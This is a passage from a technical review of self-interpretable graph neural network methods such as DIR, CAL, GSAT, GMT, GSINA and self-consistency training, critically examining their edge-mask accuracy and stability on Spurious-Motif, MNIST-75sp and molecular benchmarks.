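| b = 0.7 | 38.9% | 43.4% | 0.182 | 0.247 |
| b = 0.9 | 33.6% | 39.9% | 0.134 | 0.192 |

DIR had the highest average accuracy and precision at every level of bias. It also did better than GNNExplainer, which had a precision of 0.167 at b = 0.7 when Wu and colleagues used it to explain the ordinary networks.

In absolute terms the results are poor. A precision of 0.257 means that about 1.3 of the top five edges belong to the motif, and 0.192 means just under one. Chance accuracy is 33.3%, so a model would reach 39.9% if it classified 10% of the graphs correctly and guessed the rest. On the balanced version, the same calculation gives 20%. Wu and colleagues write that DIR's lead in precision grows with the bias, but the numbers don't clearly support this. Its lead over attention shrinks from 0.074 to 0.058, and its lead over the best baseline moves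 between 0.035 and 0.048 with no trend.

The paper doesn't specify which graphs these precisions describe, so it is unclear how they compare with chance. On graphs of the training size, random scores would have a precision at 5 of about 0.16. Attention's 0.134 at b = 0.9 would then be worse than random, which could mean that it tends to rank base edges above motif edges, and DIR would be slightly better than random. On the larger test graphs, random scores would reach only about 0.04. Both methods would then be well above chance, and the same 0.134 could mean that attention tends to rank motif edges above base edges.

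Wu and colleagues conclude that DIR "has an advantage in discovering causal features". This is reasonable as a comparison with the other methods they tested, but on average about four of the top five edges DIR highlights are not part of the label's cause.

DIR could also reach this average in very different ways. It might find one motif edge in almost every graph, or all five in a fifth of the graphs and none in the rest. In the first case, its top five edges would be nearly useless as an explanation, because one edge of a house looks the same as one edge of a crane. In the second, DIR would recover the motif in some graphs, and we would then need to find out which ones. The distribution of precision across graphs, split by motif and base, would distinguish these cases.

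The accuracies would be more informative if they were similarly split by whether a test graph's motif and base match. At b = 0.9, standard training scores 33.6%, which could come from a model that uses only the base or from one that performs poorly on large graphs in general. A model that uses only the base would be right on every matched graph and wrong on all the others, while one that performs poorly on large graphs would do about equally badly on both groups.

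All the methods also had a validation set without the spurious correlation, which a user would often lack. Wu and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training and which models to keep. If the validation set had the same bias as the training set, a base reader would score 90% on it at b = 0.9 and might look like a good choice. Building an unbiased validation set requires knowing which correlation is spurious, and people with real data usually hope to learn that from the mask. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the scores are probably better than those a user would get from biased data alone. The validation graphs are about as small as the training graphs, so they didn't help with the change in size.

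Later methods have done better, but high bias is still difficult. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, no method exceeds 45% accuracy at b = 0.9, and DIR's ROC-AUC at that level is about 0.49, no better than random.

### Keeping a fixed quarter of the edges

Choosing r = 0.25 has an effect that precision at 5 doesn't capture. To calculate it, we need to know whether the paper counts each edge once or as two directed entries, as PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.motif_generator.house* does. Wu and colleagues' averages must count each edge once, because a connected graph with 25.4 nodes needs at least 24.4 edges. If their figure of 35.4 included both directions, the average training graph would have only 17.7.

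DIR keeps a quarter of the edges, or about 33 of the 131.1 in an average test graph. A house has only 6 edges, so even if DIR ranked all of them first, the other 27 kept edges would be wrong. The precision of the kept subgraph is at most 6/33, or 18%, for a house or a crane and 15% for a cycle. Even a perfect ranking would pass the classifier nearly as many irrelevant edges as there are in the entire base of an average training graph, which has about 29.

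In an average training graph, the same ratio keeps about 9 edges, enough for the motif and three or four others, which is a sensible margin. The problem arises only because the number of kept edges grows with the graph while the motif does not. GOOD's version of the code multiplies the ratio by the number of edges in each graph and rounds up. No single ratio suits both sets, because keeping exactly 6 of 131 edges would require an r of about 0.046, which would keep only 2 edges of a 35-edge training graph.

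The ratio doesn't directly limit precision at 5, because DIR always keeps the five highest-scoring edges, so it can't explain a top five that is mostly wrong. But anyone who treats the whole kept subgraph as the explanation, or assumes that DIR's prediction depends only on the motif, should expect most of that subgraph to come from the base graph.

In GOOD's version, the rest of the graph can also affect the prediction through the node vectors. The classifier starts from vectors already updated by two rounds of message passing over the whole graph, so a kept node can carry information about discarded edges near it. Even if the subgraph contained only the motif, the model could still have used the base.

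### Causal attention learning

Causal attention learning (CAL), by Sui and colleagues, instead weights edges without discarding any. It makes two copies of the graph. Each edge has a score from a mask M in the causal copy and a score of 1 − M in the other. Nodes get pairs of scores in the same way. There is no ratio to choose, and the number of high-scoring edges can differ from graph to graph.

CAL trains on the sum of three losses, with adjustable weights on the last two. The first trains a classifier to predict the label from the causal copy. The second trains a separate classifier to give every label the same probability when its input is only the other copy. The third trains another classifier to predict a graph's label from the sum of two vectors, one representing that graph's causal copy and one representing the other copy of a randomly chosen graph. Like DIR, CAL aims for a prediction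 that stays the same when the spurious part changes.

DIR trains a classifier to predict the label from the spurious part as well as possible, then uses its predictions to find graphs on which the shortcut fails. CAL instead trains its corresponding classifier to be uninformative. This constrains the mask very little, because the classifier can ignore its input and give every class equal probability. When the base does predict the label, training could also satisfy this loss by moving the base into the causal copy, which is the opposite of what the designers want.

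Sui and colleagues tested CAL on their own synthetic data, with 8,000 graphs, four motifs and two bases. The bases are a tree and a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph that grows by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. The share of house motifs that sit on trees is b, and the share for each of the other three motifs is 1 − b.

This shortcut is much weaker than the one in Spurious-Motif. With b = 0.9, a model given only the base could predict "house" for every tree and one of the other three motifs for everything else, and it would be right 45% of the time, compared with 90% in Spurious-Motif. All the graphs have between 230 and 247 nodes, so the test graphs are no larger than the training graphs. Each node's features record how many neighbours it has.

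Accuracy is correspondingly higher. A graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type of graph neural network, scored 90.9% after training on unbiased data and 86.0% with b = 0.9. With CAL it scored 95.1% and 93.3%. These figures can't be compared with DIR's 39.9%, because the task is much easier. But the test was stricter in one respect, because the validation set had the same bias as the training set.

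Sui and colleagues also broke down the errors by base. When the ordinary GCN misclassified a graph with a tree base, it mostly predicted "house". With CAL, the errors were spread more evenly over the classes, which is good evidence that CAL made the model rely less on the tree. Spurious-Motif results would benefit from the same breakdown.

The evidence about the masks is weaker. Sui and colleagues plotted them on example graphs, where almost all the high-scoring nodes and edges were on the motif, but they didn't report precision or ROC-AUC. Accuracy can't substitute for these measures, because much of CAL's benefit seems to come from the node scores. Setting every edge score to 0.5 reduced accuracy significantly less than setting every node score to 0.5, and the model still beat the baselines without a learned edge mask.

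## GSAT: learned edge attention compared with the true subgraph

DIR's fixed ratio suits small training graphs but keeps far too many edges of a large test graph. Miao and colleagues designed GSAT (graph stochastic attention) to limit how much information passes through the mask, without fixing the share of edges it keeps. The mask can therefore cover one small motif in one graph and several scattered motifs in another.

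### Why some scores rise

GSAT's extractor gives each edge a probability p. At every training step, GSAT draws a random subgraph by keeping each edge with probability p, and the classifier predicts the label from that subgraph. After training, GSAT multiplies each message by its edge's p instead of drawing a subgraph.

A penalty pulls every p towards a preset rate r, usually 0.7. Reducing the classification error pushes p above r on edges that the classifier needs. If all six edges of a house have p = 0.7, the complete house appears in only 0.7⁶, or 12%, of the random subgraphs, and the classifier often has too little information for a reliable prediction. With p = 0.95 on all six edges, the complete house appears in 74% of them. The penalty keeps p near 0.7 on a tree edge that makes no difference to the prediction.

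In GSAT, a score near 1 marks an edge as part of the explanation, and a score near 0.7 marks it as background. Background edges don't have to score near 0. Miao and colleagues found that values of r between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best, and that masks often got worse or less stable when r was close to 0. During training, r starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 every ten epochs (passes through the data) until it reaches the chosen value.

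### The objective and the price of an edge

The idea behind the penalty is the information bottleneck: keep what predicts the label and as little else as possible. Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With three equally likely classes, the uncertainty about the label is ln 3, or 1.10 in the natural-log units called nats, so a subgraph that settles the label carries 1.10 nats about it. If G′ is the selected subgraph, the objective is to maximize

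I(G′;Y) − β · I(G′;G)

where β sets the price of information about the graph. Both terms depend on the unknown distribution of graphs, so GSAT works with a bound on each:

I(G′;Y) ≥ average of ln P(correct label given G′) + a constant

I(G′;G) ≤ average of KL( extractor's distribution of G′ ‖ reference distribution )

Maximizing the first bound is ordinary classifier training. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference distribution ignores the input's edges and joins any two nodes with probability r. Because GSAT samples edges independently, the divergence splits into a constant and one term per edge:

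p · ln(p/r) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

With r = 0.7, the penalty for one edge is

| p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The penalty for removing an edge with certainty is more than three times the penalty for keeping it with certainty. Miao and colleagues set β to 1 divided by the number of edges, so the total is the average penalty per edge. In a typical Spurious-Motif training graph of 35 edges, raising the attention on the six edges of a house motif from 0.7 to 1 adds about 0.06 to the loss, which is small compared with the loss of 1.10 from guessing among three classes. Removing the 29 base edges would add about 1.0, nearly as much as the loss from guessing.

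GSAT's training objective therefore puts little pressure on the mask to remove information about the base. Background edges incur no penalty at p = 0.7, but a random subgraph that keeps 70% of them still reveals much of the base's structure. The hub of a wheel keeps most of its spokes, for example, so a classifier can easily tell the wheel from a tree. The bound on I(G′;G) still holds because it includes a large constant that covers every pair of nodes without an edge. For a graph with 25 nodes and 35 edges, this constant exceeds 300 nats, while identifying the base takes only about 1.1 nats. A small penalty is therefore no evidence that the mask has blocked information about the base.

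### What the theorem assumes

Miao and colleagues prove a theorem about the exact objective. Suppose every graph G contains a subgraph C such that

Y = f(C) + ε

where f is a fixed, invertible function and the noise ε is independent of G. Then, for any β from 0 to 1, selecting G′ = C maximizes I(G′;Y) − β · I(G′;G). Since C includes nothing from the base, they conclude that optimizing this objective removes spurious correlations.

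The proof rewrites the objective as

(1 − β) · I(G;Y) − (1 − β) · I(G;Y | G′) − β · I(G;G′ | Y)

The leading term depends only on the data. I(G;Y | G′) is the information the whole graph provides about the label beyond what G′ provides, and I(G;G′ | Y) is the information G′ provides about the graph beyond what the label provides. Neither can be negative, and according to the proof, both are zero when G′ = C.

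Consider only the type of each part in Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, ignoring size and position. The motif then carries 1.10 nats about the label and the base carries 0.70, so selecting the motif scores 0.39 higher than selecting the base. Selecting both also gives 1.10 nats about the label, but it reveals an extra 0.39 nats about the graph, which the objective penalizes with weight β. With β at 1/35, selecting the motif alone scores only about 0.01 higher than selecting both. Even the exact objective therefore strongly favors including the motif but only very weakly favors leaving out the base.

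Requiring f to be invertible means that each label corresponds to exactly one subgraph. Spurious-Motif meets this requirement if only the motif's shape counts, but not if the random node features count too. Molecules don't meet it, because different chemical groups can make a molecule mutagenic. Handwritten digits don't either, because the same digit can be written in different ways.

The proof also seems to fail when there is noise. G contains C, so I(G;C | Y) equals the uncertainty about C that remains once the label is known, and noise makes this positive. With two equally common motifs and noise that flips one label in ten (so the addition is modulo 2), C has 0.37 nats of mutual information with the label and 0.69 with the graph. At β = 0.9, the objective is −0.26 for C and 0 for an empty subgraph, so C does not maximize it. This doesn't affect the benchmark, because Spurious-Motif has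 no label noise and GSAT's β is small, but it matters for the claim that the theorem covers noisy labels.

Finally, C may not be the only maximizer. Any selection that encodes the label just as compactly reaches the same maximum, even if it has nothing to do with the cause.

### The 2022 results

If the theorem carried over to the trained model, GSAT's masks on Spurious-Motif would be close to perfect at every level of bias. Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on Spurious-Motif and three other datasets, comparing it with DIR and three post-hoc explainers. GNNExplainer fits a new mask for each graph, and it can also pick out a small set of node features, as *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes. PGExplainer trains one small network on many graphs to score edges, so it can score a new graph without fitting a new mask. GraphMask also trains a scoring network and penalizes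 the number of edges it keeps.

All the methods in the table use a two-layer graph isomorphism network (GIN), a standard message-passing design. The figures are ROC-AUC for the edge masks, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Mask from | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif (bias 0.5) | Spurious-Motif (bias 0.7) | Spurious-Motif (bias 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.589 |
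| PGExplainer | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| GraphMask | 0.925 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| DIR | 0.828 | 0.644 | 0.324 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.491 |
| GSAT | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.720 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.836 |

The last row starts from an ordinary trained GIN and continues training it as a GSAT model.

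GSAT recovers the true subgraph almost perfectly on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, but does much less well on Spurious-Motif. When trained from scratch, it ties with DIR at bias level b = 0.5, trails DIR at b = 0.7 and ties with PGExplainer at b = 0.9. Only the fine-tuned version is clearly ahead at all three levels. The masks also get worse as the bias grows, which shouldn't happen if the method removed the spurious pattern.

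The comparison wasn't perfectly even. Miao and colleagues tuned GNNExplainer's settings using edge annotations on the validation graphs, which a user wouldn't have. But they scored the post-hoc explainers after their last epoch and GSAT at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

Random sampling improves ROC-AUC more than the penalty does. At b = 0.9, removing the penalty lowered ROC-AUC from 0.720 to 0.663. Keeping the penalty but multiplying messages by p during training instead of sampling lowered it to 0.553. This makes sense because without sampling, a house edge with p = 0.7 is always present but weaker, and the classifier can compensate by scaling up its weights.

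### Digits that people can check by eye

In MNIST-75sp, each graph comes from an image of a handwritten digit, cut into small patches of similar pixels. The patches are the nodes, and edges connect nearby patches. Graphs average about 67 nodes and 540 edges. The patches with non-zero pixels, which make up the digit, count as the true explanation, so anyone can see whether a mask traces the digit. The variation in digit size also tests whether a method depends on a fixed number of edges.

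GSAT's ROC-AUC of 0.834 was well above GraphMask's 0.731, and its classification accuracy was 96.2%, slightly better than the plain GIN's 95.7%. DIR's masks scored 0.324, so they tended to rank the background above the digit, yet DIR still classified 88.5% of the images correctly. The background alone can identify the digit because it has a digit-shaped hole in it.

The annotation is also questionable because it treats any edge in the empty space at the left of a 3 as an error, even though that space helps distinguish a 3 from an 8. Similarly, a model might need only part of a stroke. A ROC-AUC below 1 could therefore reflect a sensible choice of evidence, although DIR's 0.324 is hard to explain that way if people want the mask to show them the digit.

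GSAT's pictures also need careful reading. Yan and colleagues point out that its plotting procedure rescales the scores within each graph, then multiplies the values repeatedly, ten times in all, to increase the contrast. If that amounts to a tenth power, a rescaled score of 0.9 becomes 0.35 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.001. A picture can therefore show a crisp digit on a blank background even when the background edges have half the rescaled score of the top edge and their raw scores are even closer.

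### Better masks without better predictions

In the results at b = 0.9, how well a mask finds the motif is only loosely related to how well the classifier ignores the base, although finding the motif should help. The table also includes IB-subgraph, an earlier model that uses the same information objective without random sampling, and PNA, a four-layer network that summarizes neighbours' messages in several ways at once.

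| b = 0.9 | ROC-AUC of mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GIN alone | none | 38.6% |
| DIR | 0.491 | 37.6% |
| IB-subgraph | 0.473 | 46.2% |
| GSAT with GIN | 0.720 | 44.2% |
| GSAT with GIN, fine-tuned | 0.836 | 39.7% |
| PNA alone | none | 61.4% |
| GSAT with PNA | 0.887 | 57.0% |

DIR is at chance on the mask and close to chance (33.3%) on the label. GSAT with GIN has a much better mask but labels only 44.2% of the graphs correctly. A model could match that by recognizing 16% of the graphs and guessing the rest. Fine-tuning improves GSAT's mask further but lowers its accuracy. IB-subgraph has the highest accuracy of the GIN models, although its mask is no better than random. Accuracy has a spread of around 5 percentage points between seeds for GSAT and IB-subgraph, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign that a better mask brings better predictions.

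Part of the explanation is that 0.72 is a weak score on graphs this large. An average test graph has about 131 edges, of which five or six belong to the motif, so on average about 35 edges outside the motif rank above a given motif edge. Judging by the penalty table, the mask also seems to leave the base visible, so the classifier can learn to use it during training and fail when the pairing changes. The test graphs are also much larger than the training graphs, which lowers the classifier's accuracy even when the mask is good.

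The type of network affects accuracy more than the mask does. PNA without any mask beats every GIN model by at least 15 points. As the bias b rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the mask score of GSAT with PNA improves from 0.833 to 0.887, but its accuracy falls from 68.7% to 57.0%, so the mask score is a poor measure of this model's reliability.

The fairest comparison with DIR uses the network from the original DIR experiments. With that network and b = 0.9, GSAT reached 53.1% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for DIR. GSAT's precision at 5 was 0.416, compared with 0.192 for DIR, so about two of GSAT's top five edges belonged to the motif.

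### Ten seeds and no clear place to stop

The post-hoc explainers' scores varied widely between runs. Miao and colleagues trained ordinary models from ten random seeds on BA-2Motifs and on Mutag, then ran each explainer on them. The models were all accurate, at about 100% on BA-2Motifs and 90% on Mutag. Yet PGExplainer's ROC-AUC on Mutag averaged 0.609 with a standard deviation of 0.171. If the runs were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of them would have scored below 0.5. GSAT's standard deviation was 0.005. The paper that introduced PGExplainer had reported 0.873 on Mutag, using one selected model.

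Each run changed both the model's seed and the explainer's, so the experiment can't separate the two sources of variation. Running an explainer several times on one frozen model would isolate the explainer's variation. This matters because two accurate models can rely on different evidence, in which case different masks could both be faithful.

PGExplainer and GraphMask also got worse with longer training, losing their good Mutag masks after five to ten epochs. Their training loss measures only how well the frozen model recovers the label from the masked graph. Keeping the right chemical group lowers this loss, but so does keeping an irrelevant pattern that happens to identify individual training molecules. Miao and colleagues think the explainers learned such patterns in the later epochs.

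The loss keeps falling steadily after the masks are most accurate, so a researcher would need annotated edges to know when to stop. The original papers recommend short training, which helps on similar data, but nobody knows whether five epochs on Mutag corresponds to five or fifty on a new dataset. Checking the loss on held-out graphs would catch patterns that identify single training graphs, but not an odd masked shape that the frozen model mishandles in the same way on every graph. Stopping while the loss is high would not solve the problem either, because GNNExplainer's loss on BA-2Motifs stayed high and its masks were poor.

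With GSAT, one can choose when to stop training by validation accuracy, which needs only graph labels. This worked well on Mutag, but results on Spurious-Motif show that accuracy and mask quality can move in opposite directions. Building the mask into the model also doesn't guarantee stability. DIR's standard deviation on Mutag was 0.288, the largest of all, and *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also found that such models give inconsistent explanations when trained from different seeds.

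### A weighted graph is not an average of subgraphs

Chen and colleagues consider the correct prediction to be the average over the subgraphs that a mask represents, so they object to models that classify a softly weighted graph instead. The two predictions can differ when a signal crosses the same edge twice, as in the earlier example, or when the classifier has any non-linear step.

Suppose a classifier detects whether two edges are both present by computing

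ReLU(w₁ + w₂ − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With both weights at 0.5, the output is ReLU(0) = 0. Now include each edge half the time. One time in four both edges are present and the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0, so the average is 0.25. The weighted graph shows no evidence of the pair, while a quarter of the subgraphs contain it.

The error also affects learning. The average output equals w₁ × w₂, so raising either weight increases it, and the model can learn during training that the pair matters. The output for the weighted graph is zero whenever the weights add up to less than 1, so small changes to either weight have no effect. The problem is worst for intermediate scores. When both weights are 0.9, the output is 0.80 for the weighted graph and 0.81 for the average. For a detector that requires all six edges of a house, ReLU(sum of weights − 5), weights of 0.7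 give 0 for the weighted graph and 0.12 for the average.

GSAT partly avoids this during training because it samples edges. A yes-or-no draw has no gradient, so GSAT uses a smooth approximation instead. At the setting Miao and colleagues use, an edge with p = 0.5 gets a weight uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The two-edge detector's average output is then 0.17, compared with 0 on the weighted graph and the correct value of 0.25. At test time GSAT uses p itself as the weight, so the detector outputs 0 again.

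Chen and colleagues propose GMT (graph multilinear net) in two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one round of message passing, which avoids multiplying them repeatedly. GMT-sam samples many subgraphs in which each edge is either fully present or absent, classifies each one and averages the predictions. GMT-sam then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on the extractor's masks, so later predictions don't need repeated sampling.

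| GIN network | ROC-AUC, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, rerun | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.653 | 47.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |
| GMT-lin | 0.761 | 0.765 | 0.806 | 47.7% | 53.1% | 46.2% |
| GMT-sam | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.735 | 60.1% | 54.3% | 55.8% |

GMT-sam also raised ROC-AUC on MNIST-75sp from 0.805 to 0.865. These gains are over GSAT as Chen and colleagues ran it, and at b = 0.9 their GSAT scored lower than the 0.720 in the original paper. They used the penalty as the formula defines it, whereas GSAT's released code uses a variant that its developers found to work better. Chen and colleagues report that the two forms perform about equally well, so the cause of the lower score is unclear. GMT-sam's 0.735 is not clearly better than the original 0.720, and with PNA its 0.853 is below the original GSAT's 0.887. The evidence for GMT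 is therefore stronger at weak bias than at b = 0.9.

Retraining the classifier gives the clearest evidence of how masks affect accuracy. At b = 0.9, GMT-sam's original classifier scored 46.8%, barely better than GSAT's, while the retrained one scored 55.8%. The extractor was frozen, so the mask stayed the same and the 9-point gain came entirely from how the classifier used it. Retraining GSAT's classifier in the same way added only about 2 points, which suggests that a better mask helps, but only if the classifier is trained after the mask has stopped changing.

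Chen and colleagues also replaced the learned scores with random ones of similar mean and spread, and measured how much the predictions changed. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as GMT-sam's, which is some reason to doubt that GSAT's mask controls its predictions. A large change is harder to interpret, because a classifier that fails on unfamiliar masks would also produce one.

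### Sparser attention

Yan and colleagues attribute GSAT's weakness to the overlap between its motif and background scores. Their model, GSINA (graph Sinkhorn attention), forces the scores apart by fixing their total. In a graph with N edges, the scores must add up to rN, where r is the chosen share of edges to keep, as in DIR. GSINA first computes a raw score for every edge, then splits each edge between "keep" and "drop" and repeatedly rescales the two columns until the "keep" column adds up to rN.

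For example, four edges with raw scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a ratio of 0.5 get weights of 0.98, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02. With a ratio of 0.25, the weights become 0.73, 0.27, 0.01 and 0.00. Unlike DIR's hard cut, this leaves every edge with some weight, even if it rounds to zero, so training can still change which edges are selected. GSINA also gives each node the highest weight among its edges and uses this in the readout, so a node whose edges all have weights near zero contributes almost nothing.

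GSINA was more accurate than GSAT, but its edge masks matched the true subgraph less closely. With GIN at b = 0.9, GSINA's accuracy was 49.9% compared with GSAT's 44.2%, but its ROC-AUC was 0.559 compared with 0.720. With PNA, its accuracy was 62.5% compared with 57.0%, and its ROC-AUC was 0.801 compared with 0.887. GSINA's precision at 5, measured with DIR's network, was about 0.10 lower than GSAT's at b = 0.5 and 0.7 and about the same at b = 0.9.

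Yan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the metric, arguing that ROC-AUC rewards a fine ranking while a top-k method decides only whether to keep each edge. This can explain some of the drop but not all of it. At b = 0.9 the GIN version uses a ratio of 0.4, which keeps about 52 of the 131 edges in an average test graph. Even if every weight were 0 or 1, a mask that kept the whole motif among those 52 would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.81, because every motif edge would rank above the 79 dropped edges and tie with the other kept edges. The actual score is 0.559, so the mask often gives motif edges low weights.

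GSINA's node weights are a likelier source of its extra accuracy. When Yan and colleagues removed them, accuracy with PNA at b = 0.7 fell from 74.0% to 58.7%, below GSAT's 64.4%. Edge-level ROC-AUC doesn't measure the node weights, so a user who looks only at GSINA's edge mask misses something its predictions depend on heavily.

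## Training again and feeding the mask back: how stable the highlighted edges are

When the true causal subgraph is unknown, a researcher can still retrain the model from another random seed and see whether it highlights the same edges. They can also feed the masked graph back into the extractor and see whether the scores change. Either check can expose a bad mask, but a model that highlights the spurious base every time would pass both.

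### Spare room in the mask

Tai and colleagues compared interpretable models trained from different seeds and traced the disagreement between their masks to redundancy, which means the masks include edges the prediction doesn't need. This happens when the penalty or limit that should keep a mask small is too weak.

Suppose the penalty leaves room for ten edges with a score of 1 in the invented graph, which has 6 house edges and 14 others. Training gives six of these scores to the house, because the classifier relies on it. The other four can go to any of the 14 remaining edges without affecting the prediction, so their placement depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. If the placement is random, two runs share only about one of their four extra edges. Both masks cover the whole house, but a user who compared the drawings would see two different explanations.

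A stricter penalty would reduce the spare room, but the same penalty has to suit every graph in the dataset. If it is loose enough for graphs whose label depends on many edges, it leaves room for extra edges in the others. People also tend to choose the penalty's strength by validation accuracy, which drops when a mask loses a needed edge but may not drop when it keeps an extra one. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, a 2026 paper from the same group, attributes the spare room to both the variety of graphs and the practice of choosing settings by validation accuracy.

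Tai and colleagues concluded that redundancy is hard to eliminate and proposed combining several trained models instead. Averaging their masks removes only the errors that differ between runs. In the example, a house edge scores 1 in all five runs, so its average is 1. Any other edge scores 1 in about 29% of runs, so if the runs are independent, it scores 1 in all five only 0.2% of the time. Averaging the five masks then raises the expected ROC-AUC from 0.86 to above 0.99. But if all five runs give a score of 1 to the same four tree edges, the average is identical to each single mask and ROC-AUC stays at 0.86.

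In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement between the masks of separately trained models. The figures in the table come from Papernotes' summary of that paper and are for SMGNN, an interpretable model that penalizes the average edge score. Benzene is a set of molecules with annotated explanations. The last two rows involve a training method described below.

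| Masks from | Disagreement, BA-2Motifs | ROC-AUC, BA-2Motifs | Disagreement, Benzene | ROC-AUC, Benzene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 10.44 | 0.993 | 16.06 | 0.844 |
| SMGNN, averaged over models | 4.99 | 0.996 | 8.55 | 0.914 |
| SMGNN, self-consistency training | 3.48 | 0.999 | 7.19 | 0.901 |
| Both | 1.52 | 0.999 | 4.14 | 0.922 |

Averaging roughly halves the disagreement, but that alone is weak evidence that the masks are better. If each average covers five models, as in the group's later experiments, independent errors would shrink by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, even if the masks were random. The rise in ROC-AUC on Benzene is much better evidence, because averaging random masks wouldn't produce it.

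On BA-2Motifs, a single SMGNN already ranks almost every motif edge above the rest, yet its masks differ a lot between seeds. The differences must be mostly in how high the background edges score, which matters little to someone who looks only at the top of the ranking. Averaging over five models also takes about five times as much training computation as using one.

### The extractor's second look

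Write F(G) for the scores that the extractor gives the edges of graph G, and G ⊙ M for the graph with its edges weighted by the mask M. Feeding the mask back means comparing

M₁ = F(G) with M₂ = F(G ⊙ M₁)

The model is self-consistent on this graph if both passes produce the same mask. Both passes use the same network weights, but the messages are weaker in the second. If all the edges around a tree node scored 0.1, the messages there shrink to a tenth of their strength, so the extractor computes its new scores from very different node vectors.

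The 2026 self-consistency paper uses this comparison to train for faithfulness. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, had already found limitations in both interpretable models and the metrics for checking them. The usual metric measures whether the model makes the same prediction when it receives only the masked graph. Tai and colleagues argue that if it does, it should also produce the same mask.

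A stable prediction doesn't always mean a stable mask. If the classifier ignores the tree, the second mask can move its spare scores to different tree edges without changing the prediction. But equal masks do guarantee equal predictions, because the group defines the second pass as giving the classifier the original graph weighted by M₂. Training for self-consistency should therefore improve this measure of faithfulness.

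Tai and colleagues train a model in the usual way, then freeze the network that computes the node vectors and fine-tune the scoring network and the classifier, adding the absolute difference between M₁ and M₂ to the loss. On BA-2Motifs and three sets of molecules, the instability before fine-tuning was mostly on edges outside the annotated explanation. Fine-tuning made SMGNN's masks more alike across seeds and raised ROC-AUC, as the table above shows.

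The method failed badly with graph attention (GAT), which has no penalty on the size of the mask. On Mutagenicity, another molecular dataset, the average edge score after fine-tuning was 99.99% of the maximum. Such a mask leaves the graph almost unchanged, so the second pass reproduces the mask. Separately trained models also agreed almost perfectly, and no predictions changed when the model received the masked graph. Yet ROC-AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.818, and a drawing of the unscaled mask would show every bond equally dark.

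According to Papernotes, the paper attributes the scores' move to the extremes to the sigmoid at the end of the scoring network, which is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. Shifting the sigmoid's input from 0 to 1 moves the score from 0.50 to 0.73, but shifting it from 5 to 6 moves the score only from 0.993 to 0.998. Scores near 0 or 1 are therefore the easiest to reproduce, and without a size penalty nothing pushes the background towards 0. Adding a size penalty to GAT brought ROC-AUC on Mutagenicity to 0.983. But GAT with that penalty is the same model as SMGNN, and the two have identical results, so this doesn't show that the method works for graph attention.

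### Why background edges move more

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* proposes that mainly background edges change because a trained extractor scores edges in three ways. Some edges get a stable high score and others a stable low score because of properties that don't depend on their surroundings, such as the features of their end nodes. The rest have no such signal, so their scores depend mainly on the messages around them. Feeding the mask back changes those messages, so only the third group's scores change much.

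The main evidence is a correlation on BA-2Motifs between how much each edge's score changed and how much its neighbouring edges' scores changed. With a weak size penalty, this correlation was stronger for background edges than for motif edges. As the penalty grew, the correlation for motif edges rose and could eventually exceed that for background edges. By then accuracy had fallen from around 95–97% to 81%, which suggests that the penalty was suppressing edges the classifier needed.

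This fits the proposal, but the scores of neighbouring edges would tend to change together anyway, because the extractor scores both edges using the vector of the node they share. Motif edges may also be stable for a simpler reason. Most neighbours of a house edge are house edges with scores near 1, so their messages hardly weaken in the second pass, while those around a tree edge may almost vanish. The house could then be stable because the mask preserves its surroundings, even if its edges carry no signal independent of them. The researchers say that they infer the three types indirectly and that their analysis isn't a causal proof.

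The paper also derives a condition for the total edge score to stay within a budget K with probability at least q. In this condition, each context-driven edge counts as

μ + ½√(q/(1 − q))

where μ is the average score of such edges. At q = 0.8 the second term is already 1, the highest score an edge can have. For any probability above that, the condition demands more room than the edges could ever use. The useful part of the argument is simply that a tighter budget leaves less score for the background, until it starts taking score from the motif.

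If background edges are less stable, one can improve a mask by lowering the scores of edges that change. The paper's method, self-denoising, replaces the original score m₁ with

m₁ × (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|)

or with 0 if the result is negative. The setting η controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a tree edge scores 0.85 and then 0.45, while a house edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78. With η = 1 the new scores are 0.51 and 0.78, so the house edge moves ahead. A tree edge that scored 0.85 both times would keep its place at the top.

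The table compares the ROC-AUC of the original masks with the results of self-denoising and self-consistency training, all with GIN and averaged over ten seeds.

| Model | Benzene: original | Denoised | Consistency-trained | Mutagenicity: original | Denoised | Consistency-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
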